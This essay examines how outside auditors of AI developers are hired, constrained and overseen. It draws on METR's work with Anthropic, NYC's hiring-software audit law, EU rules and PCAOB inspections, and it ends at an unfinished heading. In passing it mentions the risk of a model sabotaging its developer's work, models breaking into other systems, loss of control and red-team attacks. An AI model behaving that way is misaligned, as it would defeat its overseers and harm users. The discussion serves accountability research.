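Suppose Pell's draft report is harsh, and Pell can publish it only with Larkfield's written consent. Larkfield could refuse, release the model on time, and say truthfully that an outside auditor has tested it. Pell would have to break its contract to correct the impression that the audit went well. More probably, Pell would expect a refusal and offer milder wording. Publishing a mild report seems better to Pell than publishing nothing, so Larkfield would get what it wants without using its veto.

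Suppose the contract instead gives Larkfield 30 days to mark for removal any passages that would help an attacker or reveal a trade secret. Larkfield can't remove the conclusion, and Pell can describe what kind of material is missing and publish if the time runs out. On 31 March readers learn that 12 of 400 attacks succeeded and that Pell considers this serious, but not how to repeat the attacks.

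The result depends on the deadline. If Larkfield had 90 days, the report would come out on 30 May, and customers would have used the model for two months without the warning. When a report comes out after the decision it was meant to inform, the delay has much the same effect as a veto. Pell could reduce the harm by publishing its conclusion first and the details after Larkfield has repaired the weakness.

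When a company can veto publication, readers could in theory treat a missing report as a sign of bad findings. Suppose there are 200 models, 30% of them have a serious weakness, auditors examine half of them, and companies block every bad report. Readers who know which models auditors examined can infer that any examined model without a report has a weakness. Readers who don't know see 130 models without a report, 60 of which have a weakness, so a missing report raises the probability of a weakness only from 30% to 46%. A confidentiality agreement that hides the existence of an audit can therefore protect a company more than one that hides only the findings. A public register that recorded each audit when it began would remove this protection.

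### Secrets worth keeping

METR's November assessment of Anthropic shows how much redaction can matter even without a veto. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR also read Anthropic's private report, where the company put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", a point no one without access to the private report could have made.

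Most of the METR team then concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. METR was free to publish this conclusion, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic said that the details could help other developers go faster. This is a commercial reason, but also a safety reason if a faster race is more dangerous. Amodei has said that Anthropic may not redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo's terms with OpenAI contain a similar rule. But Lilian Edwards, a professor of internet law, told Krywko that redactions will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

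Evaluators can partly check a company's redactions if they can read the redacted text. When Anthropic published a report in early 2026 on the risk that a model might sabotage its work, METR (2026) read the unredacted version and judged the redactions against four criteria, including their scope. METR had less freedom to publish in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, because the participating companies had to approve any non-public information before METR disclosed it. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable but wants evaluators to publish as much evidence as they can. Outside scientists could then judge the evaluators too, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly ones.

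Security is another reason to limit what evaluators may take away. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and that in May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information. But if five evaluators each held a copy of Larkfield's unreleased model, it could be stolen from five more places. Brundage and colleagues suggest that part of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest using AI systems to summarise material that is too sensitive to share, though an auditor who used such a summary would have to trust whoever set up the system.

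These concerns justify keeping a model on Larkfield's machines better than they justify keeping Pell away from it.

### Lost access, lawsuits and safe harbours

An evaluator that publishes findings a company dislikes may not be given access again. Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic, partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. A contract could help by fixing the period of access and requiring the company to give public reasons for ending it early. Access required by law would be harder for the company to withdraw.

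When researchers test a product without an invitation, the only access the company can take away is their accounts, but it can also sue them. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertisements. In 2023 X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had published research on hate speech on the platform. A federal judge dismissed the case about eight months later and concluded that X was punishing the group for its speech. A small AI evaluator might drop a finding to avoid a lawsuit of that length.

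A safe harbour is a rule or promise that protects people who test in good faith. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks AI companies to commit not to sue such researchers or suspend their accounts. Testers need both commitments because a company's terms of use may forbid the attacks that a safety test requires. OpenAI promises a safe harbour for people who look for security flaws under its guidelines, but OpenAI writes those guidelines, and a company can generally change such a policy.

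Brundage and colleagues want both policymakers and developers to create safe harbours. Auditors would qualify only if they followed established good practice, and the protection should not leave victims without a remedy. Someone who copied customers' medical records during a test, for example, should still be held responsible. But if testers are protected only when they use approved methods, they may avoid the unusual attacks that a criminal would try.

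### Does working inside a company create sympathy for it?

Embedded evaluators see more of a company, but they also socialise with the people they are judging. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who get a badge and a desk and enjoy Friday drinks find it hard to criticise people who are almost their friends. Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the independence of those supervisors has been questioned. In 2009 David Beim of Columbia University reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervision before the financial crisis and found that its staff had often been too deferential to the banks. Carmen Segarra, an examiner stationed at Goldman Sachs, later said that the New York Fed had fired her in 2012 for refusing to soften a finding. The Fed denied this, and a court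 dismissed her lawsuit. Neither case shows that working inside the bank caused the problem, since supervisors who work elsewhere can also defer to a powerful bank.

The factory audits and the experiments by Moore and colleagues give conflicting evidence on whether familiarity makes people lenient, and neither setting is much like spending four months in the same office.

METR's record at Anthropic gives some reason for optimism. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, and called the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". After Anthropic planned changes, METR published both its original and its updated review and told readers to prefer the original. In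 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold.

However, METR wrote the May review before its staff were embedded, and published the other review only a few weeks after they were. Sympathy might take years to develop. It might also affect which questions evaluators think are worth asking, and readers could not tell this from published reviews.

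An evaluator could rotate the staff it sends to a company. Short placements leave less time for friendships to form, but a team that leaves after six weeks may only just have learned where to look. The evaluator could also have colleagues who have never worked at the company challenge the team's draft. The contract would have to let those colleagues see the confidential evidence.

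## What current audit laws and pledges demand of auditors

A law can give Pell rights that it could never win by negotiating with Larkfield, such as a right to see evidence, and can forbid some ties between the two. But most audit laws still let the audited company choose and pay its auditor. The best evidence on how such laws work comes from New York City's law on hiring software and the European Union's law on very large online platforms, which both began to apply in 2023. The rules for frontier AI are newer, and the White House accord isn't a law.

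### Hiring software in New York City

Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers that use certain software to help decide whom to hire or promote must get an independent bias audit every year. They must also post a summary of the audit on their websites and tell applicants about the software.

The audit compares how the software treats people of different sexes and races. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example: 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The women's "impact ratio" is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. Under American regulators' four-fifths rule, which is a rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 may be a sign of discrimination.

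Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the software, though it might be sued under other discrimination laws. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) argues that an effective audit must end in a determination readers can act on, such as a pass or a fail. Most of New York's "bias audits" are closer to evaluations, because they report measurements without judging them.

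The employer hires the auditor. The city's rules disqualify anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the software, and anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or the software's vendor or has a significant financial interest in either. But someone from another part of the vendor's business could quit and start auditing its software within days. The rules also don't forbid the auditor from selling the employer unrelated services. And since the law puts duties only on employers, the city can't punish an auditor under it for a careless audit.

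The auditor also has a lot of discretion. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules let auditors, or whoever sets their standards, decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor may leave out some periods of past data as long as the report discloses this. An employer with one bad year could therefore look for an auditor willing to leave that year out, which would be a form of opinion shopping.

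Lam and colleagues work with BABL AI, a firm that performs these audits. In the method they propose, the audited company runs the statistical tests and the auditor checks its work. They argue that an auditor who ran the tests would lack the distance to judge them. They concede that testing by the auditor may protect better against rubber-stamping, and an auditor who relies on the company's tests also relies on its data.

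### How many employers published an audit?

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators looked for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software. Others may have decided that the law didn't apply to them, which is easy to do because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could run the same software on the same applicants, and only one would need an audit if the other said that its recruiters' opinions counted just as much as the score. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that nobody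 outside the company can tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

An employer might also have paid for an audit, disliked the result and kept it private. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and a published audit would give the plaintiffs evidence. An employer with a bad ratio may therefore be better off breaking the law than publishing the audit.

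The published results are hard to interpret. Wright and colleagues collected 386 impact ratios, and 96% were above 0.8. The software may treat most groups similarly, but employers with worse ratios also had more reason to stay out of the sample.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for much longer, from July 2023 to November 2024. In hundreds of hours, they found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies used applicant tracking software, though the law doesn't cover all such software. The city keeps no public collection of audits, so the researchers had to look through careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. Some employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the old one. One report disappeared before the researchers had saved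 a proper copy.

### What the published audits leave out

Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and Gerchick and colleagues found that these gaps could often hide a ratio below 0.8. Suppose an employer knows the sex of 2,000 applicants. The software advances 500 of the 1,000 men and 450 of the 1,000 women, so the women's rate is 0.9 times the men's. Another 400 applicants leave the question blank, and the software advances 200 of them. If 200 of those 400 were women and the software advanced only 60 of them, the ratio for all applicants would be just under 0.8.

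The prescribed measure can also miss disparities in who gets interviewed. If the software gives scores, the auditor reports what share of each group scored above the median. But an employer with 1,000 applicants may interview only the top 50. If men and women were equally likely to score above the median, the auditor would report a perfect ratio of 1 even if nearly all of the top 50 were men.

Some audits use data from several employers, or artificial "test data" when there isn't enough real data. Even if a ratio calculated this way is right for the software in general, it may be wrong for a particular employer, whose applicants and jobs may be different.

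In 2024 Groves and colleagues published interviews with 16 experts and practitioners who had worked with the law. As Gerchick and colleagues summarise the study, auditors had trouble getting the data they needed. Most employers rent their software from vendors, which hold the training data and the details of how the software works, so an auditor may need the cooperation of a company that has no duties under the law. The auditors also worried that bad actors could exploit the law's vague wording to cherry-pick data or to follow its wording but not its purpose. The study also analysed public comments and found that industry lobbying had shaped the definition of which tools the law covers.

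These problems differ from those in Gujarat, where the factories filed their audits but many of the readings were false. In New York, the researchers didn't show that auditors were falsifying results. An employer could more easily avoid the audit, or get an accurate answer to a narrow question.

### The State Comptroller's review

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, mainly by responding to complaints. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined its work from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

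The department had received only two complaints in those two years. When the Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software, only three reached the right place. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*.

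If the department catches only one violation in 17, an employer that risks the maximum fine has an expected penalty of about $32,000 a year. Even that figure assumes the department imposes the maximum every time it finds a violation. Lawyers and an audit could cost many employers more than this.

Complaints are a particularly poor way to enforce a law about hidden software, because applicants who aren't told about the software don't know there is anything to complain about. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had the most trouble finding violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted audits.

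The department promised improvements, and DLA Piper warned employers to expect stricter enforcement. The city also passed *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (New York City Council, 2026), which orders a study of how such tools affect employees. A public register of which employers use the software, including those that consider themselves exempt, would help more, because a study won't find missing audits.

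### Online platforms in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act covers a much smaller group of companies, and they can't easily claim to be exempt. Article 37 applies to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated by name because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each has to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditors check whether the company has met its duties under the Act, such as assessing the risks its service creates and explaining how it moderates content.

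The independence rules are stricter than New York's. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the matters being audited in the 12 months before the audit, and it must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. It can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee can't depend on the result. The platform must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises, answer its questions, and not unduly influence it.

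The platform still chooses the auditor. Large accounting and consulting firms did most of the first round of audits, which the platforms published in late 2024. EY audited Google and Meta, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X. Holistic AI, a much smaller firm that specialises in AI, audited Wikipedia.

EY also audits the financial accounts of Meta and of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Article 37 allows this because a financial audit does not count as a non-audit service. The overlap may even help, since EY already knows both companies. But in the incentive model from earlier, *F* would also include the profit from the financial audit, so EY has more to lose if it displeases either client.

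None of these would count as third-party audits under the definition in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024). The paper reserves the term for audits by organisations with no contract with the company, such as universities, journalists and regulators, and treats the large accounting firms as second parties.

Unlike auditors in New York, Article 37 auditors must reach a conclusion. Hartmann and colleagues explain that the report must describe the auditor's methods and main findings and end in an opinion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". It must also list anything the auditor couldn't check. After a negative opinion, the auditor must recommend specific changes and a timetable for them. The platform then has a month to accept the recommendations or explain why it won't.

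However, readers may learn very little from the overall opinion. Under the Commission's detailed rules, a negative conclusion on any one duty makes the whole opinion negative. A platform with 40 duties and an independent 95% chance of passing each would have only about a 13% chance of avoiding a negative opinion. A platform that fails 30 duties also gets the same label as one that fails a single minor duty, so readers who want to compare platforms have to go through the conclusions one by one.

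The Commission's rules also require the platform to give the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. If the Act requires a platform to act "without undue delay" and the platform interprets this as a week, the auditor can test whether the platform met that target. It is harder to judge whether a week is reasonable, and an auditor who wants to be hired again may prefer not to raise the question.

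The platform must publish the report within three months of receiving it. It may remove confidential information, such as trade secrets, from the public version, but it must give the Commission the full report and its reasons for each removal.

No EU body licenses these auditors or routinely inspects their files. The Commission can demand information from them when it investigates a platform, and it can fine the platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the rules. The Digital Services Act also lets approved researchers apply for platforms' data, so they may sometimes discover what an auditor missed. Hartmann and colleagues criticized the draft AI Act for lacking a similar right.

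### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act usually doesn't require outside audits of risky systems. Companies that make AI for uses the Act lists as "high-risk", including hiring, must show that their systems meet its requirements, but makers of hiring software can assess this themselves. New York City, by contrast, requires an outside audit of some software that could be sold across Europe based on the maker's own assessment.

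An outside assessment is compulsory mainly for AI in products that already needed one, such as many medical devices, and for some biometric systems. The assessor is a "notified body", an organisation, often a private company, that a national authority has approved and monitors. It must be independent of the maker and the maker's competitors, must not have helped design or sell the system, and must not offer consulting that could compromise its judgement. The maker can normally choose among notified bodies, so it can still shop for a favourable opinion, but an authority can withdraw a lenient body's approval.

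In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for hiring software and similar uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

Other rules apply to general-purpose models. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable ones have had to evaluate them, including by simulated attacks, and reduce serious risks. The Act doesn't require outside evaluators, but companies that sign the safety chapter of a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, promise to have independent external evaluators test their models for the most serious risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

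The code treats evaluators as independent if they don't depend on the company financially, operationally or in their management, and if the company doesn't control their conclusions. A company may skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe. It may also skip it if it has looked for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and failed to appoint any.

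The second exception is understandable because few evaluators are qualified, but the company decides who qualifies. Larkfield could reject two strict applicants, report that nobody suitable had applied, and test the model itself. It would have to tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, and the Office could ask to see the applications.

Unlike New York's department, the AI Office can also evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if it doesn't have enough information or suspects a serious risk. It can demand access to the model, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that refuse. This power is a form of public appointment, although only as a backup, and the chance of a repeat test raises *q* for the company's own evaluator.

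### Illinois, California and Virginia

Three U.S. states passed measures on third-party AI audits in 2026. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes them. The coalition campaigns for such laws, and its experts advised legislators on several of these measures.

Illinois created demand for audits with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which requires frontier developers to get an independent third-party audit every year. The Act also sets rules on the auditor's access, how long the results must be kept and what must be published. Each developer must publish a safety framework and update it yearly, covering matters such as how it assesses catastrophic risks, its cybersecurity and its internal governance. It must also publish a report before it deploys a new or modified frontier model.

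An auditor in Illinois will therefore be able to compare what the developer does with a written framework. This improves on New York's law, which gives auditors a number to calculate but nothing to compare it with. But the developer writes the framework itself, so the value of the audits will depend partly on whether auditors can criticise the framework as well as check compliance with it.

California's AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and forbids anyone not on it from offering or carrying out an AI audit. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency is to bring together working groups to develop standards and procedures for "independent verification organisations", the bill's term for outside auditors.

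The Illinois and California laws may both apply to the same auditor. Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, so an auditor that examines one of them under Illinois law could also need to register in California. Developers will probably also want seats in the working groups. They know their systems best, but they would be helping to write the standards for their own auditors.

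In HB 797, Virginia has so far only directed its Joint Commission on Technology and Science to recommend legislation for licensing auditors under a state agency. If this goes to plan, legislators could consider a bill in early 2027.

### The rules side by side

The table includes the White House accord but omits California and Virginia, whose measures concern who may conduct audits rather than who must undergo them.

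| Regime | Who must be audited | Who chooses and pays | Independence rule | Publication and oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employers using certain hiring software | Employer | No part in making or using the software, and no job with or significant stake in the employer or vendor during the audit | Summary on the employer's website. Nobody inspects auditors |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Platforms with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Platform | No related consulting for a year before or after, no fee that depends on the result, and a limit of ten years | Report with confidential parts removed. The Commission gets the full report and can question the auditor |
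| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Makers of certain products and biometric systems | Maker, from a list of approved bodies | No part in the system, no conflicting consulting, and independence from competitors | No duty to publish the full assessment. National authorities monitor the assessors |
| EU code of practice | Developers of the most capable models, if they sign | Developer | No financial, operational or management dependence | Summaries of safety reports where necessary. The AI Office can appoint its own experts |
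| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Developer arranges the audit | Independent third party | The Act sets rules for publishing results |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Company | "Independent", without a definition | Auditor reports to a committee of the company's board. No oversight of auditors |

None of these regimes assigns auditors at random or pays them from a common fund, the approach that worked in Gujarat. The EU's rules on platforms are the most detailed about the auditor's other business with the company, but the auditor still depends on the company for next year's contract.

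### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a two-page document with four layers of control.

First, a company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. This monitoring covers risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The company should also make sure its models don't break into other systems. Second, an internal team should check that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls work. Fourth, an independent committee of the board should receive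 reports from everyone involved and make sure the company acts on them.

This resembles how large companies organise their financial controls. The board committee could be valuable because an auditor who reports to independent directors is less exposed to pressure from the managers whose work is under review. But the directors owe their duties to the company, and the four layers include no public report. If Pell told Larkfield's board that the safeguards were weak, Larkfield's customers might never find out.

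The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies did agree to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the accord says that legislation might eventually make sense.

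The accord doesn't address conflicts of interest, nor does it define who is qualified to be an auditor or what makes one independent. As Desai points out, two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. One might let a team of specialists spend six months examining how it trains its models, while the other might pay a consulting firm to spend a week confirming that its safety team holds meetings. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, and independent review of the auditors' work, but warns that an expensive process could shut out smaller developers.

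Existing products could fill the gap quickly. Desai welcomes a new service from the American accountants' professional body and a company called AIUC. The service combines a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. It might suit a bank that wants to know whether a customer-service agent leaks data. It's less clear that the service would show whether a developer could lose control of a new frontier model, but the accord wouldn't stop a company from relying on such a service.

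### The deadline of 31 December

In early December the six companies agreed on dates with the White House's SI Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. (SpaceX now appears on the list in place of xAI, which it owns.)

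Under these dates, an auditor may have to sign a contract a month before the standards exist. Larkfield could hire Pell on 31 December, agree on a price and scope, and then spend January deciding which standards Pell will audit it against. Pell would be in a stronger position if its contract let it widen the scope after reading the standards, or say publicly that they were too weak.

As of 6 December, none of the six companies appears to have named an auditor hired to meet the deadline. Anthropic and OpenAI already host outside evaluators and may decide that one of them is enough. The accord's wording, "an independent external auditor or evaluator", would support this. But most of those evaluators have agreed to study particular questions, not to judge whether all of a company's controls work. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's arrangement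 will create meaningful oversight even on its own terms.

The deadline may matter more at companies that have said less about outside evaluation, but a few weeks leaves little time to compare auditors or negotiate access. A company in a hurry is likely to hire a firm it already knows, perhaps its financial auditor or a consultant. That firm may be competent, but it would also have the most other business with the company to protect.

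The pledge also sets no date for finishing the audits, so a company could meet the deadline by hiring an auditor on December 31, even if it still had no report a year later.

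## Oversight of the auditors: accreditation, inspection and penalties

Nobody is responsible for checking whether the auditors hired under the White House accord do their job properly. Auditors of listed companies in the United States have had an independent overseer since 2002, and its record is some of the best evidence on whether inspections make auditors more careful.

### What an oversight body does

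If an oversight body for AI auditors existed, Pell would have to register with it before signing any audit of a frontier developer. The body would set standards for how auditors plan their tests, record the results and handle conflicts of interest. After Pell audited Larkfield, inspectors would review Pell's files, question its staff and decide whether the evidence supported the conclusion. They would publish at least some of their findings. If Pell had concealed the 12 successful attacks, the body could fine it or cancel its registration.

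Inspection raises *q*, the chance of discovery in the incentive model. If inspectors reopened half of all audits and noticed a concealed defect 60% of the time, *q* would rise from 5% to about a third, and the loss needed to keep Pell honest would fall from $200 million to about $30 million.

An auditor who wants to hide a defect can keep it out of the files, so oversight bodies need rules on what auditors must record. For an AI audit, that might mean a log of every test, including the ones the auditor abandoned.

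Accreditation is a cheaper form of oversight. An accreditation body checks that an auditor has trained staff, written procedures and rules on conflicts of interest, and it may watch the auditor at work. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, sets requirements like these for firms that certify how companies manage AI. Pell could meet all of them and still be wrong about Larkfield. To find such an error, someone has to reopen the audit or, better, repeat the measurements, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

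### When accountants reviewed each other

Before 2002, American audit firms inspected one another. *Auditing the auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) explains that the profession set up this system of peer review in the 1970s, when Congress was considering outside regulation. Every three years, a firm that audited listed companies had to let a reviewer, usually another audit firm, examine its procedures and a sample of its work.

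Audit firms chose their own reviewers. Lennox and Pittman collected 1,982 review reports from 1997 to 2007. Reviewers gave a clean opinion in 96.8% of them and an adverse opinion in only ten reports, though nearly half of the clean reports listed some weaknesses. Firms were more likely to change reviewers after a critical opinion, so they were apparently shopping for favorable ones. In December 2001, Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean review, shortly before Andersen admitted shredding documents about Enron.

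A separate board was supposed to supervise the profession, but the accountants' professional body paid for it. When the two disagreed about how much authority the board should have, the professional body stopped funding it.

Peer review still produced some useful information. Lennox and Pittman cite earlier research that found firms with clean reviews gained clients and firms with bad ones lost them. Another study, using an insurer's private data, found that firms with bad reviews tended to overwork their staff and take on risky clients.

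### How the PCAOB works

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) took over the inspection of listed companies' auditors. It employs its own inspectors, so audit firms can't choose who examines them. Most of its money comes from compulsory fees on brokers and on listed companies, which pay in proportion to their market value. The SEC appoints its five board members, exactly two of whom must be accountants, and approves its budget and rules.

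The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and most others every three years. In 2025 it reviewed 64 audits at each of the Big Four: Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. It picks most of these audits because they look risky and a few at random. Inspectors record a deficiency if the auditor didn't have enough evidence for its opinion. As the PCAOB (2026) explains in its latest report on KPMG, a deficiency does not necessarily mean that the company's accounts were wrong. Similarly, if Pell called Larkfield's safeguards robust after trying only ten attacks, the safeguards might be robust, but Pell wouldn't have enough evidence to say so.

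When PCAOB inspection replaced peer review, critics doubted that full-time inspectors could match the up-to-date knowledge of peer reviewers, who were practising auditors. The PCAOB replied that its inspectors had an average of 12 years' experience in public practice. An AI oversight body could not hire inspectors with comparable experience, because nobody has been testing frontier models for 12 years.

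### Did inspection improve audits?

Some foreign governments have refused to let PCAOB inspectors examine their auditors, even when those auditors' clients sell shares in the United States. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with auditors it could not. Those open to inspection more often warned that a client might soon fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of adjusting their profits. The two groups had looked alike before inspections began, and the effect appeared even in countries that already had their own audit regulator. Countries that shut inspectors out may differ in ways that mattered only later, but this is still fairly strong evidence that the prospect of inspection makes auditors more careful.

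Every auditor of a listed company in the United States is open to inspection, so no such comparison is possible there. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2015) instead examined what happened after critical reports. In 2009 the PCAOB, worried that auditors were missing weaknesses in companies' financial controls, told its inspectors to concentrate on this. The auditors that inspectors then criticised most became stricter. The predicted chance that a client would later get an adverse opinion on its controls was 2.0% if inspectors had found few deficiencies at its auditor, and 5.2% if they had found many.

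DeFond and Lennox do not think the criticised auditors gave more adverse opinions only to protect themselves, because the extra opinions tended to go to companies whose accounts were wrong. Fees also rose at the largest firms, which suggests that auditors were doing more work. However, they cite another study that found no significant link between inspectors' criticism of how small firms judged clients' survival and the warnings those firms later gave. They also cite interviews in which auditors dismissed many deficiencies as differences of professional judgement.

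Lennox and Pittman's results are less favourable to the PCAOB. Clients had responded to the earlier peer reviews, but an audit firm's market share did not change after a good or bad PCAOB report. They attribute this to what the PCAOB's public reports leave out. Peer reviewers gave each firm an overall opinion and published the faults in its procedures. The PCAOB gives no overall opinion, and by law it must keep criticism of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problem within 12 months. Lennox and Pittman conclude that outsiders know less about audit firms than they did under peer review.

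*PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality* reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It compared the reports with measures such as how often companies later had to correct their accounts, and found that PCAOB reports distinguished good auditors from bad ones while peer reviews did not. Both findings could be right, because Lennox and Pittman measured how clients responded to the reports, and a company might read that its auditor is careless and see no reason to switch. If Larkfield's managers choose its auditor, publishing poor inspection results may do little unless insurers and customers read them too.

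### The PCAOB in 2026

The PCAOB has recently come under political pressure. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), an article on Columbia Law School's blog, reports that the House of Representatives voted in 2025 to abolish the board, but that the Senate dropped the measure. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members. The new chairman is a retired EY auditor, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*.

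In January the SEC cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million, and the PCAOB chairman's pay by 52%. In *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*, SEC chairman Atkins (2026) defended the cuts as careful use of what amounts to a tax on companies, and called the SEC's supervision a "crucial check" on the PCAOB's power over audit firms. The PCAOB has since approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's consent, as Umesh (2026) reports in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*.

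The PCAOB is also changing how it works. In August it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* describes a proposal to stop requiring the largest audit firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls. A board member said in the PCAOB's *Statement on the Proposed 2026-2030 Strategic Plan* that inspections would focus more on firms' quality control systems. This would move the PCAOB closer to accreditation. The public might also learn less, because the law keeps most criticism of those systems secret.

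Inspectors found deficiencies in 26% of the Big Four audits they reviewed in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. EY's rate fell from 37% to 28% to 5% over the same three years. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, according to Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*.

The Columbia article questions whether better auditing explains all of this. It puts the odds of chance alone producing the Big Four's improvement between 2024 and 2025 at 1 in 14,000. It suggests that the board or the SEC removed some of the inspectors' findings, but acknowledges that this is speculation. A firm has 30 days to challenge a draft report with the board and may then ask the SEC to intervene. The four firms' reports all carried the same date in 2025, but in 2026 the dates were spread over nine weeks, with EY's last.

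Other figures are inconclusive. The next two largest firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, also improved, but about a third of their audits still had deficiencies. Inspectors faulted 66% of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026), so they are still finding problems. The Big Four's rate was only 12% in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. A change in which audits the PCAOB selected could also have lowered the rate.

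The law keeps challenges to draft findings secret, so outsiders can't tell whether auditors got better or inspectors got weaker. An oversight body for AI could avoid this by publishing how many draft findings its board removed and why, and by having outsiders repeat some of its inspections.

### KPMG and the leaked inspection lists

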